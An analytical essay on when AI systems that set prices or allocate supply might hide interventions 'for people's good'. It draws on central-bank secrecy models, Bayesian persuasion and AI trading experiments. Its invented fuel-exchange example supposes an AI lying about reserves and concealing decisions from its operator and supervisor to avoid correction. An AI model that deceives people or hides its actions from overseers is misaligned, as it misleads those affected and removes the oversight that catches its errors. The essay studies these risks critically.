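# Benevolent concealment by AI systems that manage economic coordination

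## What it means for an AI system to hide an intervention for people's good

Benevolent concealment means hiding an action from people to benefit them or the group they belong to. Governments and central banks have long practised it. The Bank of England, for example, has made emergency loans to banks and disclosed them only afterwards. The same issue arises for AI systems that coordinate economic activity by setting prices, sharing out a limited supply, matching buyers with sellers or deciding what information each side gets. Such a system intervenes when it changes any of these to alter a collective outcome. If the intervention works better when nobody knows about it, a system built to produce good collective results may have a reason to hide it.

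In an invented example, an AI system runs a region's fuel exchange. Demand is 100 units a day, and a pipeline fault cuts supply to 95. The system controls a reserve of 60 units and can cover the gap by quietly releasing 5 a day. If the shortage became known, drivers would fill their tanks early, demand would jump to 130, and the gap of 35 a day would empty the reserve before the end of the second day. So the system conceals the shortage. Ten days later, nobody has panicked and every buyer has had fuel, but only 10 units are left in the reserve, and a hospital fleet's emergency plan still relies on 60. The concealment will have done little harm if the pipeline comes back on day eleven, but if it is still out on day thirteen, the region will face the shortage with nothing in reserve.

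Economists would call the calm in this story an equilibrium, a state in which nobody can do better by changing only their own behaviour. The fuel market has two equilibria, because a driver gains nothing by queueing early while everyone else buys as usual, but queueing early is sensible once everyone else is hoarding. News of the fault moves the region from normal buying to hoarding.

Welfare is the measure of collective benefit that a model or system aims to raise, usually the sum of each person's gains. Madmon and Tennenholtz (2025), in *Position*, give a small example in which the equilibrium does not maximize welfare. Two parties each choose an AI model to bargain for them, and one of them can add a tool that looks up market prices. Each does best with a cheap model whatever the other does, and the tool benefits the party that has it, so they end up with 3.90 each, or 7.80 in total. A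 mediator that bans the tool raises the total to 8.47, but the party that lost the tool gets 3.85, down from 3.90.

A total can rise while someone loses, as the hospital fleet does. The reward that designers choose may not reflect that loss at all. In *Exploring cooperation mechanisms via deep reinforcement learning in network common-pool resource games* (2026), for example, the simulated planner earns reward only for the average resources that players hold, which can be high even when inequality is large.

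### Silence, omission, disguise and lying

The exchange could hide its release in several ways. It could publish nothing about the reserve. It could issue a daily bulletin that gives supply and demand but omits the line for the reserve. It could disguise the release by booking the 5 units as ordinary pipeline deliveries. Or it could lie, answering 60 when the hospital's fleet manager asks how much is in the reserve.

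The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008) gives the traditional definition of a lie as a statement that the speaker believes to be false, made to another person with the intention that the other person believe it. Someone can deceive without lying by packing a bag for a holiday they will never take, by keeping silent, or by saying something true but misleading. For example, the exchange would mislead the fleet manager about the reserve if it truthfully told the manager that it had filled every order this week.

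Philosophers disagree about whether keeping someone ignorant counts as deception. Some hold that preventing a person from acquiring a true belief is enough. Others reply that being ignorant is different from being mistaken, and Carson's *Lying, deception, and related concepts* also distinguishes withholding information from deception. The fuel exchange does both. A driver who has never thought about the reserve is only ignorant, but the fleet manager believes something false, and the exchange's continued silence lets that belief stand. "Concealment" covers both cases because it means keeping others from learning of an intervention by any method.

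These definitions depend on belief and intention, and people disagree about whether a program has either. For an AI system, the practical test is what its outputs do and why it produces them. The exchange conceals the release if its outputs keep others from learning of it, and the concealment is benevolent if the system selected those outputs because they raise welfare by its own measure.

### Secret cases and secret rules

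Suppose that before the fault the regional authority had published a rule allowing the exchange to release up to 5 units a day from the reserve without announcing it at the time. Drivers still would not know that a release was under way. This would be a secret case, an intervention whose details are hidden but whose governing rule is public. The fleet manager would know that 60 is a maximum and could keep a tank of its own or ask for a guaranteed minimum. Under a secret rule, the exchange also hides its policy of making unannounced releases, so the fleet manager has no reason to ask for that guarantee.

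In *Deep Secrecy*, the legal scholar Pozen (2010) draws a similar distinction for governments, building on work by the sociologist Kim Lane Scheppele. A secret is shallow when outsiders know that something is being withheld from them, and deep when they do not know even that. People facing a shallow secret can decide to investigate, protest or protect themselves, but vigilance does not help against a perfectly deep one. Pozen treats depth as a continuum that depends on how many people know, what sorts of people they are, how much they know and how soon they learn it. A secret case at the fuel exchange would be mostly shallow, since drivers would know that quiet releases happen but not that one is happening this week.

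Deep secrets can be kind, as in Pozen's example of a surprise party, which fails if the guest suspects anything. He notes that Scheppele's account doesn't allow for such cases. But unlike a surprise party, a secret rule about fuel reserves has no set date on which people find out about it.

Publishing the rule also has a possible drawback, because drivers would know that any quiet day might be a release day, and nervous ones might top up more often. Information design, the branch of economics that studies what to reveal to whom, generally assumes this drawback away or builds it in. As Madmon and Tennenholtz describe it, the mediator commits to a scheme for sending signals and people form their beliefs in light of it, so the mediator can keep individual cases secret but people know the rule it follows.

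### Who does not know

Three groups might not know about the intervention. The participants are the people, firms or software agents whose behaviour the system coordinates, which in this example means everyone who buys fuel. The operator is the company that runs the exchange and is responsible for it. The supervisor is the public authority or independent body entitled to inspect both.

The quiet release works only if drivers don't know about the shortage, because their extra buying would widen the gap from 5 units to 35. If the operator and the supervisor are told, demand stays at 100 as long as they keep the news to themselves. They can also do things that drivers cannot, such as warning the hospital, bringing in fuel by road or deciding that ten days of quiet release is enough.

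A system that hid the release from its operator or supervisor would therefore need some other reason. One is the risk of leaks, which still fits the original purpose of preventing panic. Another is that the operator or supervisor might refuse the release. If the regulator ordered the exchange to hold back 40 units for hospitals, the exchange could cover the gap for only four days, and a system scored on daily shortages would score worse. Concealment would then protect the system's decision from correction rather than prevent panic. If the system had misjudged the pipeline repair or never counted the hospital, nobody could catch the error. This is why hiding the release from an operator or supervisor differs in kind from hiding it from drivers, even when both are meant to benefit the public.

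It also matters who hides the intervention. If an AI system reports everything to the company operating it, but the company withholds that information from the supervisor, the failure is the company's, and a better-behaved AI system would not by itself fix it.

### Four conditions

The claim that a coordinating AI system would come under pressure to hide its interventions is a chain of four conditions:

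1. The system's reward, or the goal its operator gives it, is a collective outcome.
2. Disclosing the intervention lowers that outcome.
3. The system can detect that it does.
4. The system is able to hide the intervention.

Any of these can fail, and then the argument fails with it.

Researchers have already built systems with a collective reward. In *Using deep reinforcement learning to promote sustainable human behaviour*, Koster, Pîslar and colleagues (2024) had groups of four people share a pool of 200 units. Each round a planner handed out units, and the players chose how much to keep and how much to return. Whatever they returned grew by 40 per cent. The researchers trained an AI planner on simulated players that imitated human ones, and rewarded it according to the total that players took home. With real people, it produced a surplus about 150 per cent greater than the best of three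 simple rules. Players saw a table of what everyone received, so the planner could not hide its allocations, and it had no way to send or withhold messages.

The same experiments give some reason to doubt that openness must make a mechanism less effective. Koster and colleagues studied what their planner did and wrote a simple rule that imitated it. The rule was to share roughly in proportion to what each player returned until the pool was nearly full, then to share more equally. They explained the rule to players, and in one experiment it did as well as the AI planner. In a larger experiment against a retrained planner, it produced slightly less surplus but a more equal division, and players judged it fairer and preferred it. The experiments compared two different mechanisms, so they do not isolate the effect of disclosure, but any surplus lost under the explained rule was small.

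Transparency can raise or lower welfare among software agents. In *Who Should Know What?*, Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues (2026) had copies of ten language models trade with one another and varied how much each knew about the others' private values. In an auction with three buyers and three sellers, giving traders exact values instead of rankings cut Claude Opus 5.5's gains from 94.6 to 64.1 per cent of the maximum, as sellers asked for more and buyers offered less. In a barter game, the same change raised Claude Sonnet 5's gains from 72.1 to 85.6 per cent. The traders learned one another's valuations but were not told of any intervention by whoever ran the market, so the study shows that transparency can lower welfare, but not that disclosing an intervention would.

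Detection is easier than it sounds. A system that has only ever kept quiet has no record of what an announcement does, and the simulated players in the pool game could teach a planner how people respond to offers but not to news. But a language model could get further by reasoning, since accounts of bank runs and panic buying are common in the text it learned from. Trial and error could also teach a system to leave information out, even if it has no notion of secrecy. If the fuel exchange chooses which lines to print in its bulletin, and its score drops after days when the reserve line appears, training will favour bulletins without that line.

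An AI system's ability to hide an intervention depends mostly on its environment. For example, if a meter on a reserve tank reports directly to the regulator, the regulator can see when the system releases some of the reserve, whatever the system's reward. Such monitoring matters because language models have concealed their actions in some tests of deception.

### Systems that coordinate economic activity now

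The fuel exchange has a collective goal, controls a supply that everyone needs and can choose what to publish. None of the main systems in use combines all three. Trading programs in financial markets together move prices, but each works for its owner's profit. Ride and delivery apps have more control, since their software sets prices and matches drivers with customers, but they still mainly serve the company's goals. Their customers see one quote and little of how the software reached it.

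Route guidance comes closest to the goal of intervening for people's good. Navigation apps can alter traffic for a whole town without anyone intending it. *Navigation services amplify concentration of traffic and emissions in our cities* (2024) describes how, in 2017, they sent so many drivers through Leonia, New Jersey, that residents could not get out of their driveways. Google has since tried to use that influence for collective benefit. In *The power of collaboration*, Arora and Kreidieh (2026) report a six-month trial in ten US cities. On alternating days, Google Maps steered trips away from roughly 100 congested road segments per city and onto routes with similar travel times. The trial changed the recommended route for under 2 per cent of observed trips. Speeds rose by about 2 per cent on the targeted segments and by about 0.35 per cent across all the roads affected.

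This fully counts as an intervention, and Arora and Kreidieh don't mention any notice to drivers. But Google's researchers designed it, limited it and published the results. The routing software played no part in deciding whether to disclose it, and there is no obvious reason to think that drivers offered an equally quick route would have behaved worse if they had known.

The newest group is language-model agents. A language model is a program trained on large amounts of text to produce more text. It becomes an agent when someone connects it to tools and lets it carry out a task over many steps, such as searching, haggling and paying. In 2024 it still seemed natural to treat such systems as advisers. *Generative AI as Economic Agents* (Immorlica, Lucier and Slivkins, 2024) described them as having "limited agency", with the user able to veto any action that mattered.

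By December 2025 the AI company Anthropic had experimented with letting AI agents trade for people without a human veto. *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long market in which Claude models bought and sold belongings for 69 Anthropic employees, who had $100 each. Claude interviewed each person beforehand, and the agents then posted offers and closed deals on their own. They made 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total. Anthropic says it does not think people should deploy agents this way in the real world.

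The company ran four versions of the market at once and hid the differences between them from participants until the end. In two versions, each person had an even chance of getting a weaker model. For the same item, the stronger model sold for $2.68 more and bought for $2.45 less, in a market where the median price was $12. Yet people rated the two models' deals as equally fair. The researchers hid the difference for the sake of the study, and each agent worked for one person with no collective goal. Still, people on the losing side did not notice the difference, so a supervisor cannot count on participants to discover a hidden intervention from its effects.

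*Magentic Marketplace* (Bansal, Hua and colleagues, 2025) describes a Microsoft simulation in which every invented customer and business has its own agent, in markets of up to 100 customers and 300 businesses. A customer's gain is the value of having the request met minus the price paid, and the value counts only if the order includes everything the customer asked for. Consumer welfare is the sum of those gains. Each agent again serves one side, and the only part of the market that everyone uses is ordinary software for search, messages and payments.

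When Bansal and colleagues raised the number of results the search tool returned from 3 to 100, consumer welfare fell by 4.3 per cent with GPT-4o and by 65.4 per cent with Claude Sonnet 4, perhaps because the agents talked to more unsuitable businesses and tended to accept early offers. Both models are now well out of date, and newer ones may handle long lists better. Still, an operator that tuned this market for consumer welfare would have shown customers' agents fewer options, and so withheld information for the customers' good. It could have done this openly, since the harm came from the length of the list and nothing in the experiment suggests that an agent would choose worse if it knew its list was short.

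## Economic models in which central bank secrecy raises welfare

Economists have mostly used models of central banks to study when disclosure can make a collective outcome worse. Central banks are the public institutions that manage a country's money, set short-term interest rates and lend to banks in trouble. They are in much the same position as the fuel exchange.

In these models, secrecy can raise welfare for three reasons. It may let a central bank raise employment by surprising people with inflation. It may keep people from relying too heavily on the central bank's announcements. In a banking crisis, it may calm depositors by hiding which banks the central bank has helped. Each result depends on assumptions about what people know and want, and most of the dispute among economists is over those assumptions.

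### Surprise inflation

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, started from a relationship common in the economic theory of the time: unemployment falls below its normal level only when inflation is higher than people expected. Firms and workers often agree wages in advance, for example. If prices then rise faster than they allowed for, labour becomes cheaper in real terms and firms hire more. As a formula:

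u = u* − λ(π − πᵉ)

Here u is unemployment, u* is its normal or "natural" rate, π is inflation, πᵉ is the inflation people expected, and λ is a positive number that gives the strength of the effect.

Barro and Gordon (1983), in *Rules, Discretion and Reputation in a Model of Monetary Policy*, gave the policymaker a cost to minimize in each period:

cost = (a/2)π² − b(π − πᵉ)

The first term is the harm from inflation, which grows faster as inflation rises. The second is the benefit of surprise inflation. Both a and b are positive weights. Barro and Gordon assumed that the policymaker has the same objective as a representative private person. Taxes and unemployment benefits hold employment below the level that would be best for everyone, so people would gain if surprise inflation raised it. Surprise inflation also reduces the real value of government debt, which spares people some taxes. The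 United States had about $1 trillion of public debt in 1981, so each percentage point of surprise inflation was worth about $10 billion to the government.

Suppose a = 1, b = 4 and people expect no inflation. At first, inflation does almost no harm, and each point brings a benefit of 4. The policymaker does best to raise inflation until the extra harm, aπ, equals the extra benefit, b. This happens at π = b/a, or 4 per cent. The harm is then 8 and the benefit 16, so the cost is −8, a net gain.

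But 4 per cent is the policymaker's best choice whatever people expect, and people can work that out. They therefore expect 4 per cent, so inflation is still 4 per cent but no longer a surprise.

| Expected inflation | Actual inflation | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (people trust a binding rule) | 0 | 0 |
| 4 (people foresee the policymaker's choice) | 4 | 8 |
| 0 (people trust a promise) | 4 (the policymaker breaks it) | −8 |

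Delivering zero inflation when people expect 4 per cent would not help either, because unemployment would rise above its normal rate and the loss would be 16. Kydland and Prescott compared the problem to building on a flood plain. A government may prefer that nobody builds there and may threaten never to pay for flood defences. But once the houses are up, defending them is the best choice, and builders know this beforehand. A law against building would work better than the threat, just as a binding rule on inflation works better than case-by-case judgement.

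Barro and Gordon note that the outcome in the best row of the table is feasible only when people "can be systematically deceived" into expecting low inflation. In the terms used for the fuel exchange, it needs a secret rule, with a public promise of zero and a hidden policy of 4. *A Positive Theory of Monetary Policy in a Natural Rate Model* (Barro and Gordon, 1983) explains why such a policy cannot last. People forecast inflation by solving the policymaker's problem, so their forecasts are right on average, and unemployment ends up the same as if the policymaker had never tried to lower it. This holds even though the policymaker shares the public's aims, because the public can predict what a well-meaning policymaker will do.

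Reputation can partly replace a binding rule. In Barro and Gordon's version, after a surprise people expect the bad outcome for one period and then trust the policymaker again. With the numbers above, a surprise gains 8 now and loses 8 next period. Because the policymaker gives next period slightly less weight than this one, it would still break a promise of zero inflation, so people would not believe that promise. If it values next period at 90 per cent of this one, the lowest inflation rate it can credibly promise is about 0.2 per cent.

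This check works only because people can see afterwards what inflation was. A policymaker that could hide a broken promise would face no penalty, and people who knew it could do this would have no reason to trust its promises.

Cukierman and Meltzer (1986), in *A Theory of Ambiguity, Credibility, and Inflation under Discretion and Asymmetric Information*, studied a policymaker that can obscure its aims but not hide them completely. The weight it puts on stimulating the economy drifts over time, and only the policymaker knows the current weight. The public sees how fast the money supply grows, but the policymaker controls that growth imprecisely. When money grows quickly, people learn only gradually whether the policymaker's aims have changed or the growth was a control error.

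The public's forecasts are right on average, so surprises average zero. Yet the policymaker may choose a less precise method of control than the best one available, because imprecision lets it choose when surprises occur. Suppose the benefit of a surprise is 6 per point in a slump and 2 per point in normal times. A surprise of +1 in the slump and −1 in normal times yields a net benefit of 6 − 2 = 4, although the two surprises sum to zero.

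This comes closer to a workable case for secrecy than the simple surprise does, because it holds even when the public understands the system. But Cukierman and Meltzer describe the policymaker's objective as politically motivated, so what benefits the policymaker need not benefit the public. Looser control also leads to higher and more variable money growth. The policymaker is most tempted by secrecy when its aims are hardest to predict and when it cares little about the future, which is also when the public would most want to know what it is doing.

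### Overreaction to public announcements

Morris and Shin (2002), in *Social Value of Public Information*, give a second argument for silence, which doesn't depend on surprise or drifting aims. In their model, a large group of people each choose a number. Each person wants that number to be close to both the true state of the economy, θ, and the numbers other people choose. They put weight r, between 0 and 1, on matching others and weight 1 − r on matching θ. An investor is in this position when profit depends both on what a company is worth and on what other investors will pay for it.

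Everyone hears the same public announcement, y, and each person also has a private piece of information, x. Both contain random errors. The precision of a signal is one divided by the variance of its error, so a more precise signal is a more accurate one. Call the public precision α and the private precision β. In the only equilibrium, each person chooses

action = [αy + (1 − r)βx] / [α + (1 − r)β]

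If r were 0, people would weight the two signals by their precision. As r rises, they give less weight to their private information. The announcement gives people information about both the economy and what everyone else has just heard, so it is especially useful to anyone trying to match what others do. Relying on it is rational, but any error in the announcement moves everyone in the same direction.

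Whether that is bad depends on how one measures welfare. In Morris and Shin's model, the gains from matching others cancel out across the population, because one person's success at second-guessing is another's failure. Only closeness to the truth remains, and the average squared error is

[α + (1 − r)²β] / [α + (1 − r)β]²

With r = 0.75 and private precision fixed at 1, the formulas give these results:

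| Public precision | Weight people put on the announcement | Weight that accuracy alone would justify | Average squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no announcement) | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 1/8 | 0.33 | 0.11 | 1.33 |
| 1/2 | 0.67 | 0.33 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

A poor announcement is worse than none, and a good one is better. Morris and Shin found that a small improvement in public precision lowers welfare only when

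α/β < (2r − 1)(1 − r)

When r is one half or less, the right-hand side is zero or negative, so a better announcement always helps. The right-hand side expands to −2r² + 3r − 1. Its slope, 3 − 4r, is zero at r = 0.75, where the expression reaches its maximum of 0.5 × 0.25 = 1/8.

Svensson (2006) based a reply on that maximum in *Social Value of Public Information*, a comment on the original article. Even in the case most favourable to secrecy, making an announcement more precise does harm only if its error variance is more than eight times that of a single person's private information. At r = 5/8 or 7/8 the factor is nearly eleven. Svensson thought this extremely unlikely for a central bank, because it spends far more on collecting and analysing data than any private person does, and cited evidence that the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, had forecast the economy better than private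 forecasters had.

Svensson also considered the simpler choice between making an announcement and making none. An announcement raises welfare whenever α/β exceeds 2r − 1. This threshold is always below 1, so a central bank should make an announcement even if it is only as well informed as a typical investor.

Morris, Shin and Tong accepted these conclusions in *Social Value of Public Information*, a reply in the same journal issue, but added two points. First, the hurdle of 2r − 1 can be high when matching matters a great deal. At r = 0.95, public information must be at least 90 per cent as precise as private information to be worth releasing. Second, the original model assumed that errors in public and private information are unrelated, which fails when everyone, including the central bank, has absorbed the same mistaken conventional wisdom.

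In their example, two people have private information that contains a shared mistake. The central bank has two readings of the economy, one contaminated by the same mistake and one free of it. It can publish its best estimate, which uses both readings, or discard the contaminated one and publish a less precise estimate. If r is 0.5 and both readings are equally noisy, the average squared error is 0.389 with the best estimate and 0.347 with the less precise one. Svensson answered that a central bank that averaged private signals would absorb only half as much of the shared mistake. On that assumption, the best estimate does much better than the less precise one, with an error of 0.2. This part of the dispute depends on who shares whose errors, which could differ from one market to another.

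Morris and Shin also worried that public announcements would discourage private research. *Optimal and Robust Disclosure of Public Information* (Ui, 2022) models that effect and counts the money people save by doing less research. If the policymaker does not know what research costs people and judges each policy by its worst-case welfare, more precise announcements are always better in the Morris–Shin game. They can still lower welfare at some research costs, so the result supports openness as the cautious policy but does not prove it best in every market.

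The argument also depends on people wanting to act alike. Morris and Shin found that people instead rely too heavily on their private information when they do better by avoiding the crowd, as drivers choosing between two roads do.

The strongest objection to using the model to decide whether a system should reveal its own interventions is that the model gives a reason to withhold noisy estimates, while a coordinating system has almost no uncertainty about what it has just done. In one of Morris and Shin's examples, Australia moved from monthly to quarterly trade figures because officials thought that errors in the monthly ones were making markets too volatile. But Morris and Shin themselves suggested that central bankers are well informed about their own intentions, so announcing those intentions should bring people's beliefs closer to the truth. A fuel exchange could use the model to justify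 holding back a shaky forecast of when the pipeline will reopen, but not to justify hiding a release of exactly 5 units.

### Hiding which banks received help

In a banking crisis, by contrast, the central bank might gain from hiding a fact that it knows exactly. *Fighting Crises* (Gorton and Ordoñez, 2016) models depositors who are unsure what their bank owns. Each bank holds an old asset, such as a mortgage, which is good with probability p and otherwise worthless. It also wants to invest K of its depositor's money in a new project, which succeeds with probability q. If the project fails, the depositor receives a share of the old asset instead.

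Before deciding whether to leave the money in, the depositor can pay to examine the asset. Doing so prevents a loss only if two things would both have gone wrong: the asset is worthless and the project fails. The expected benefit of looking is therefore

(1 − p)(1 − q)K

and the depositor looks if this exceeds the cost. Gorton and Ordoñez call that a run, although it differs from the usual picture of a crowd at the door. Each depositor worries about what the bank owns and not about what other depositors will do, so there is no panic that feeds on itself as there is in the fuel market.

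If K = 100, q = 0.9 and looking costs 2, the benefit of looking is 10 × (1 − p), which exceeds the cost once p falls below 0.8. In normal times, when p is 0.9 for example, nobody looks and every bank can invest. Bad banks survive alongside good ones because telling them apart is not worth the cost.

If house prices fall and p drops to 0.7, looking is worth 3, so every depositor looks. Out of 100 banks, about 30 turn out to hold worthless assets. Those banks lose their deposits and cannot fund projects that were worth funding. A bank could shrink its project to about 67 so that looking is no longer worth the cost, but that also sacrifices good investment.

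The central bank can instead pick a third of the banks, of average quality, and swap their assets for safe government bonds. If it keeps the names secret, a depositor at any bank sees a one-in-three chance that the bank holds bonds and a two-in-three chance that it holds an asset of quality 0.7, for an average of 1/3 × 1 + 2/3 × 0.7 = 0.8. Looking is now worth exactly 2, no more than it costs, so depositors leave their money in. The rescue protects all 100 banks, although only a third receive bonds.

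If the central bank names the banks that borrowed, depositors at those banks relax, but depositors at the other two thirds know that their banks still hold assets of quality 0.7. They inspect those assets, and about 20 banks lose their funding.

Secrecy also has losers. Those 20 banks still hold worthless assets, and about two of them will also have projects that fail. Their depositors lose the 100 that examining the assets would have saved. The deposit terms compensate depositors on average, because others receive good assets worth more than they are owed, but this does not repay the depositors who lose.

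The full model differs from this example in ways that weaken the case for secrecy. Banks vary in quality, and each knows its own. The central bank gives the same number of bonds for any asset, so a bank with a good asset gives up more by swapping it. Such a bank also has less to lose if information leaks. Weaker banks are therefore the ones that borrow. Removing bad assets from circulation raises average quality faster than removing average ones, so the central bank can swap fewer assets. If quality in the example is spread evenly between 0.6 and 0.8, swapping the weakest 27 per cent is enough.

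Disclosure also turns out to be less destructive. When the central bank publishes names, any bank missing from the list invites scrutiny, so in the best equilibrium with disclosure, every bank borrows and no runs occur. This is expensive because the bonds are backed by taxes, which distort the economy, and because the central bank recovers less money than private owners would from the assets of failed banks. Secrecy does better because it calms depositors while the central bank swaps the assets of only 27 banks instead of 100, so the case for it depends on the size of that saving.

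Secret lending can do worse than open lending if the central bank misjudges the terms. In *Fighting Crises with Secrecy*, the published version, Gorton and Ordoñez (2020) identify the key instrument as the "haircut", the amount by which the central bank undervalues the assets it accepts. A small haircut draws in every bank and saves nothing. With a somewhat larger one, only the weaker banks borrow. The best policy is the largest haircut that doesn't set off runs. Beyond that point, some depositors start to examine their banks. With a very large haircut, no bank borrows secretly, every depositor examines their bank, and the crisis continues as if the central bank had done nothing.

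### Why borrowers keep quiet

Borrowers themselves could undermine the secrecy about their names. A bank that has swapped a doubtful mortgage for a government bond could reassure its depositor by showing the bond. If every borrower did so, depositors could identify the banks that had not borrowed, and the pooling would collapse.

Stigma, the loss a bank suffers when others learn that it took emergency help, prevents this. It arises in the model because weaker banks are the ones that borrow, and a bank's relative quality persists into the next period, when the bonds are gone. A bank that reveals its loan therefore tells depositors that its assets are likely to be worse than average, and it may face a run even after the crisis has passed. While secrecy holds, the bank gains nothing by revealing the loan, since its depositor is already leaving the money in. Banks that did not borrow also stay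 quiet, because disclosing that would invite an examination.

This reverses the usual explanation, in which central banks keep borrowers' names secret so that stigma does not deter banks from asking for help. Ordoñez called secrecy "the end, not the means" of emergency lending in an interview for the American Economic Association's *Quietly preventing a bank run* (2020). Central banks hid borrowers' names in 2008, but this does not show which explanation is right or whether the secrecy helped.

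Ordoñez also accepted that secrecy might encourage banks to take bigger risks and politicians to use public money more freely, but argued for tackling those incentives directly instead of through disclosure that makes the rescue less efficient. The model leaves out both problems, which are two of the main reasons for publishing the banks' names. It takes the quality of the banks' assets as given and assumes that the central bank chooses whatever policy maximizes welfare.

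Gorton and Ordoñez also describe an alternative that does not require secrecy. The government could require banks with good assets to pay into an insurance scheme and banks with bad assets to draw on it. Insured depositors would have no reason to investigate their bank's assets, and the scheme would need no taxes because the banks would fund it. Banks might not join voluntarily, because strong banks would subsidize weak ones. But a government that can compel them to join does not need to hide anything from depositors, so secrecy is a second choice for cases where insurance is missing or comes too late.

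### What people know in these models

Both arguments that silence can raise public welfare assume that people understand the policy. In Morris and Shin's game, people know how precise the announcement is and how others will use it. In the banking model, the central bank announces at the start whether it will publish the names of banks that borrow, and it can commit to that choice. Depositors know the terms of the loans and the share of banks that borrowed, but not whether their own bank did. At most, these models support keeping individual cases secret under a rule that the public knows.

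The rescue programme calms depositors because they know that a third of banks hold bonds. A depositor who had heard of the fall in house prices but not of the bond swaps would still put average quality at 0.7, and would still examine their bank's assets. The rescue therefore requires the programme to be public and the names of the participating banks to be secret.

As with the fuel exchange, neither argument requires hiding information from a supervisor, since an auditor could read the full list of borrowers without changing any depositor's decision. The policymaker in Cukierman and Meltzer's model, however, gains its advantage by hiding shifts in its own aims, and would lose it if someone could inspect those aims and report on them.

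### When participants can study the policymaker

Kydland and Prescott assumed that private people, or those they hire, know as much about how the economy works as the policymaker does and have some idea of what the policymaker is trying to achieve. This is a strong assumption about a committee of central bankers, whose members change their minds and retire, but it would be much closer to the truth for software that participants could examine. A trading firm with a copy of the program could test it on thousands of imagined shortages, slumps and bank failures and record its responses. Even without a copy, a firm could learn a good deal from the program's past decisions.

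The surprise motive would then weaken further, because people could watch the copy produce 4 per cent inflation after promising none, rather than having to guess that a well-meaning system would be tempted to do so. The ambiguity in Cukierman and Meltzer's model would also disappear if the program's objective were fixed and open to inspection. It would return if the operator could secretly change the weights in that objective, so participants would need to know about updates as well as the original code.

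Readable software could also provide the commitment that human policymakers struggle to make. In Barro and Gordon's model, the policymaker cannot credibly promise zero inflation because nothing stops it from changing course later. The promise could be believable if it were written into code that participants can check and that the operator cannot replace without notice. Such code could also make people believe a lender's promise to keep borrowers' names secret during a crisis and publish them afterwards.

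Individual decisions, however, are harder to keep secret when the rule behind them is public. If the fuel exchange's rule for releasing reserves depends only on pipeline flows that everybody can see, anyone with a copy of the rule can calculate today's release, even if the exchange doesn't announce it. In the banking model, borrowing can stay secret because each bank's decision depends on knowledge of its own assets that depositors don't have. A coordinating system would need similar private inputs, or some deliberate randomness, to hide individual cases from people who had studied it.

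People who understand a policymaker can also take advantage of it. *Kites and Quails* (Bonomi and Uppal, 2024) models large investors who know that the central bank wants to avoid unsettling them. They choose their positions with that in mind, which makes it harder for the bank to set the interest rate the economy needs. The bank responds too weakly to economic shocks, and its advance guidance about interest rates becomes less informative. Bonomi and Uppal propose appointing a central banker who cares less about market stability than society does, rather than keeping the bank's aims secret. Investors then have less to gain from trying to influence policy, and the guidance can become more informative. An operator could also give market stability less weight in a program's objective, and would need to publish that choice because the remedy works only if investors know about it.

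## Models of advice systems that withhold information for the common good

A navigation app or a review site can only give advice, which its users are free to ignore, whereas a central bank can lend money or change an interest rate. Economists have still found reasons for an adviser that wants the best for everybody to withhold information, because one user's choices affect other people. Without those effects, a well-meaning adviser could tell each user everything, since someone who reasons well never does worse on average by knowing more.

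### Committing to a rule for what to reveal

Much of this work builds on *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011), which examines whether anyone can sway a fully rational person who is aware of the attempt. In its example, a prosecutor wants a judge to convict. Both know that 30 per cent of defendants are guilty, and the judge convicts when guilt is at least as likely as innocence. The judge would acquit everyone without an investigation, and would convict 30 defendants out of 100 if an investigation always revealed the truth.

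The prosecutor can do better by choosing an investigation that incriminates every guilty defendant and three in seven of the innocent ones. Out of 100 defendants, it incriminates 30 guilty and 30 innocent people. The judge knows how the investigation works, so he infers that an incriminated defendant has exactly a one in two chance of being guilty, and he convicts all 60. The judge is not deceived, but he gains nothing from the investigation, because 70 of the 100 verdicts are correct, the same number as if he had acquitted everyone.

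A well-meaning adviser could use the same trick. Suppose the fuel exchange's pipeline is faulty on 70 days out of 100, and drivers hoard whenever they think a fault is more likely than not. If the exchange reports the truth every day, drivers buy normally on 30 days. If it instead shows a green light on all 30 sound days and on 30 of the faulty ones, drivers who know this rule will conclude that a green light means a 50% chance of a fault, so they will buy normally on 60 days.

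This works only if the exchange commits to the rule beforehand. Otherwise it would have an incentive to show green every day, and drivers would realize this and learn nothing from the light. Kamenica and Gentzkow think commitment is realistic in some settings. For example, US prosecutors must disclose evidence that favours the accused, and medical journals require researchers to register a trial before enrolling patients. They also show that a sender who can commit does at least as well as one who can't, so their results set an upper limit on what communication can achieve with a rational audience.

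### Sending one user to find out for the rest

*Implementing the “Wisdom of the Crowd”* (Kremer, Mansour and Perry, 2014) models an adviser with a benevolent reason to withhold information. Users arrive one at a time and choose between two options, such as two roads or two hotels. Option one has a fixed payoff between −1 and 5, and option two has a fixed payoff between −5 and 5, with all values in each range equally likely. Nobody knows an option's payoff until someone tries it. The adviser sees every result and wants the highest average payoff across all users.

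The first user picks option one because it pays 2 on average and option two pays 0. If the adviser publishes the result, the second user tries option two only if option one paid less than 0, which has a 1/6 chance of happening. Otherwise everyone stays with option one permanently, even though option two might have been much better.

Now suppose the adviser keeps the result to itself and recommends option two whenever option one paid less than 1, a chance of 1/3. A second user who receives this recommendation knows that option one paid something between −1 and 1, or 0 on average. That equals the average for option two, so the user has no reason to refuse. If only the second user ever tests option two, and the adviser then recommends whichever option proved better, the averages are:

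| What the adviser does | Chance that the second user tests option two | Second user's payoff | Each later user's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveals nothing | 0 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Publishes every result | 1/6 | 2.08 | 2.25 |
| Only recommends | 1/3 | 2.00 | 2.42 |

The second user does no worse than with no adviser, but gets 1/12 less than under full publication. The loss comes from cases in which option one returned between 0 and 1, because a user who saw that result would have chosen option one. Each later user gains about 0.17, twice what the second user loses, so secrecy raises the users' combined return with even one later user.

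The adviser could also get the extra testing openly, by paying for it. If option one paid 0.5, the adviser could publish the result and offer the second user 0.5 to try the other option. Such payments would average 1/12, the same amount that the second user loses under secrecy. Kremer and colleagues note that an adviser with a large enough budget could pay for any amount of testing. In this example, withholding makes the second user bear a loss that the operator could have covered.

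Kremer and colleagues prove that the best policy also uses later users as testers when option one yielded more than 1. The third user accepts this risk because a recommendation of option two often means the second user has already tried it and found it better. The number of testers stays below a fixed limit however many people follow, so in a large crowd the average loss from imperfect testing shrinks towards zero. If the adviser also hides users' places in the queue and they think every position equally likely, each user wants what is best for the average user, so the adviser can test as much as it likes.

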